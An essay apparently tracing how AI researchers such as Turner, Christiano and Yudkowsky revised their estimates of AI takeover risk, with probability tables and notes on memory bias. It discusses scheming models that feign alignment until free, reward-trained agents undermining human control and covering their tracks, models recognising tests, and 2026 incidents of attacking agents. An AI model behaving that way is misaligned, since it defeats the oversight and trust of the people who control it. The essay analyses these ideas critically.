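Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026. Early in his career he proved theorems about why certain ideal agents would tend to seek power, and people often cited these theorems in support of the classic argument. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), he said that he had wasted thousands of hours because of a confused idea about how AI systems learn, and that he had become more optimistic after rejecting it.

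He mainly criticized the "counting argument" for scheming. A model can score well in training because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has some other goal and is behaving as they want until it can act freely. The argument is that training will probably produce a goal of the second kind, because there are many more of them.

Turner replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every possible solution that gets those 992 right gets the others wrong. If training picked among these solutions at random, the network would fail on nearly every new problem, but it learned to add. Training favors some solutions over others, so counting the possible solutions doesn't show which one it will produce.

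This is the same objection Garfinkel made about airplanes with open windows, but supported by an experiment. Turner therefore changed his view partly because of a flaw in an argument and partly because of a fact about neural networks. He didn't claim to have shown that alignment is easy, and he still worried about misuse, concentrated power and people deliberately turning models into agents.

Readers who replied found two weak points. Some said that Hubinger and others had never counted possibilities in that way, and had meant the possible settings of a network's internal numbers. Another asked why Turner thought scheming was so improbable, even if the counting argument failed. Someone who rejects a bad argument returns to the probability they held before it, but they still need reasons for that probability.

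In October 2026 Turner put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he called this an intuitive judgment based on his experience in AI safety, not the output of a formal model. He said researchers may be unable to predict what the largest training runs will produce or to keep the resulting systems aligned with human intentions, and he wanted the leading companies to slow those runs. In September he had given a similar figure in *The Guardian* for an AI takeover, without a time frame.

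Turner's view may have changed less than it appears. His 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. In the comments, a reader asked about powerful AIs trained for a very long time to achieve outcomes in many different settings. Turner answered that this "could be a very bad idea", because developers who train for agency might well get it, though he didn't think it obviously led to doom. Companies now train their agents in much this way. If that is why he changed his mind, his theory stayed the same and companies began doing what he had said could be dangerous. This explanation fits both texts, but it is a guess, because the reasons he gave in October were broader.

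Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he resigned because Google had signed a military contract with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* instead attributes his departure to concerns similar to Coxon's. Given Turner's own account, his resignation can't be used to date his fear of extinction. A short profile on the Future of Life Institute's site, *Alex Turner*, quotes him as thinking that AI "will go very wrong by default", but it is undated, so it can't be placed before or after the 2024 essay.

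### Six numbers from Paul Christiano

Christiano has given more figures than almost anyone else, and several of them appeared within ten weeks.

| Date | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover, no deadline | 22% |
| September 9, 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 9, 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
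| November 2026 | Misalignment stops people living normally within one year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | "maybe 20 percent" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years if the labs take no proactive steps | near 50% |

The first figure comes from a post that the Longterm Wiki summarises, and the September figures are in a footnote to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He gave the November one-year estimate in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The 20% comes from a lecture quoted in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026), and the last figure is in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026).

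In headlines, his one-year estimate rose from 4% to 10% and then to 20%, but the 20% covers a wider set of outcomes than a takeover. The 10% was also less exact than press reports such as *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) made it seem. Someone who still believed 4% could honestly say "more like 10% than 1%", because the halfway point between 1% and 10% is about 3.2% when measured by ratio. He may well have become more worried that autumn, but these numbers don't establish it. In September, he had warned that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

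His two September estimates, a 4% risk in the first year and 15% over three years, imply that he expects the later years to be more dangerous than the first. If nothing happens in the first year, the risk over the next two is 1 − 0.85/0.96, or about 11%. This increase makes sense if superintelligence is more likely to exist in those years.

The larger change since 2023 is in his timeline. That year he told Patel there was a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be capable of a project as large as surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. In November 2026 he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a single year if developers don't slow down. On the same assumption, he put the risk of a takeover at significantly more than 10%. Together these figures imply that the risk of a takeover if superintelligence arrives is at least about 30%. In 2023 he put the total risk at 22%, and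 if he was then nearly certain that very powerful AI would arrive eventually, his conditional risk was also close to 22%. That risk has probably risen, but by much less than his timeline has shortened.

His reasons match this. The first reason in his September statement is that AI may soon automate AI research. The second is the danger from how developers train agents, which is to get as much reward as they can. Christiano writes that it had long seemed theoretically possible that this would lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and that public evidence from recent incidents suggests to him that the possibility is not just theoretical. This is what an update on evidence should look like, because the hypothesis came from the old argument and the summer's events made it more probable.

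Christiano's view of how AI could cause disaster has changed too. In 2023 he expected society to come to depend on AI systems that might one day stop acting in people's interest. Fortune (2023) reported that he told an interviewer that an AI that "comes out of the blue and kills everyone" was not the most likely way for people to die. His 2026 statement is mostly about a rapid intelligence explosion, which is much closer to the scenario he had spent years disputing with Yudkowsky. Garfinkel could reasonably ask why Christiano's level of concern has stayed fairly high while the route to disaster changed. Christiano has a good answer, since AI research is now much closer to being automated than it was.

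### An old fear and a new machine

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier helped develop the Lean theorem prover writes that he had always believed some computational processes, once started, would steer the world beyond human control. He had also seen one technique after another begin as mysterious "AI" and end as ordinary, limited software, and he expected language models to do the same. New evidence changed his mind about that, though he still thinks they learn far less efficiently than people.

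He had long been convinced of the conditional risk, but experience changed his mind about what it applied to, so both theses are partly true of him.

He puts unusual weight on the fact that some of the attacking agents sacrificed themselves for the benefit of the group. He accepts that basic security measures could have prevented the attacks, but argues that even someone who had known every mistake in the setup wouldn't have predicted the self-sacrifice. He concludes that developers don't reliably get what they train for.

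He then argues that future good behavior will be nearly worthless as evidence, because models will know when someone is testing them. If so, his estimate should hardly fall however well the next models behave. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if he would have discounted good results just as heavily before seeing the bad ones. It also means that the incidents of 2026 may fix his opinion permanently, even though they cover only a few months.

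Some of the reaction to the attacks was a change in how people felt about AI risk. The title of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, describes something like Carlsmith's experience of accepting an argument for years before it seemed real.

### People who hardly moved

In 2025, MIRI's researchers held, as they had for years, that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. But Bensinger and colleagues shortened the timeline, writing that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

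Bad news can't raise an estimate as high as theirs very far. Someone at 95% has odds of 19:1. Evidence three times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong raises those odds to 57:1, or about 98%, a change too small to notice. Equally strong evidence in the other direction lowers the estimate to about 86%. It is therefore more useful to look at how very worried people respond to good news, such as GPT-4's grasp of ordinary human values. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected machines to lack it.

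Yudkowsky reversed his view of superintelligence once, long before language models. In the late 1990s he wanted to build one as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He dropped that assumption in the early 2000s after thinking harder about where values come from. His early essays survive, so this account doesn't depend on his memory. The reversal is strong evidence that his estimate of conditional risk came from philosophical argument, as the prior-conviction thesis holds. It also shows that he could then abandon a belief he had organised his life around.

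In 2023, LessWrong members discussed how their estimates had changed. One wrote that they had updated only their view of the public, thinking that more people might now see the problem. Another thought the technical details of language models were evidence of a lower threat, and warned against counting the same consideration twice by updating each time one rehearses one's own argument.

Some sceptics have been just as steady. The Irish writer Mark O'Connell, who has listened to these predictions for a decade, argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype about AI and help the industry attract investment. That could be true whatever the risk is. A sceptic who gives only such reasons hasn't said what an AI would have to do to worry him. The same complaint is fair against anyone who puts the risk at 95% without saying what would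 lower that estimate.

People who became less worried are harder to find in public, and the known ones changed their minds for different reasons. Garfinkel and Turner found flaws in arguments, while the response of politicians and the public reassured three of the worried participants in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The LessWrong member who thought language models less threatening is one of the few who became less worried because of the models themselves, but that remark was made before the agents of 2026.

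### How far to trust these accounts

Nearly all of these histories rely on people's own accounts of what they believed, and those accounts are unreliable. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked students for their views on busing children to integrate schools. Later the students joined a discussion in which a well-prepared speaker argued them out of those views. Asked to recall their original answers, the students remembered them as close to their new opinions. A researcher who says "I was always worried about this" could be making the same mistake.

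People can also remember a change as larger than it was. In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross found that students who had taken a study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had said at the time. The course hadn't noticeably improved their grades, but the students expected to have improved, so they adjusted their memories to fit. Bregman's story of the sceptic who laughed and then saw the truth is the kind that people tend to make neater when they remember it. His account may be accurate, but it would be stronger if something he wrote in 2024 supported it.

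Converts also get more attention than everyone else. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI researchers, 60 become much more worried in a year, 60 become much less worried, and the rest don't change, so the average stays the same. If 30 of the first group write about it and only 3 of the second do, readers will see ten conversions to worry for every one away from it. Something like this is likely, because newly frightened researchers have an urgent reason to speak, while those who have stopped worrying can work on something else. Sceptical newspapers may prefer stories about researchers who stopped worrying, but they have to find someone willing to tell one.

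A new argument is also different from new data. When Gowers reads a book for the first time, he may be right to change his mind, but others read the same argument in 2014. If a hundred mathematicians read it and become worried, there is no more evidence about AI than before, but a hundred more people who are good at finding mistakes in proofs have checked the reasoning. That counts for something, though less than if the argument were a proof.

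Recording estimates when people make them avoids relying on memory later. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched 89 people's answers to identical questions before and after a single event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so nobody had to recall their earlier views. No AI system did anything new in between. Christiano's, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dated forecasts have a similar advantage over Hinton's and Bengio's recollections. The best record of Gowers's earlier view is probably the three-hour recording from January 2025, which nobody has released.
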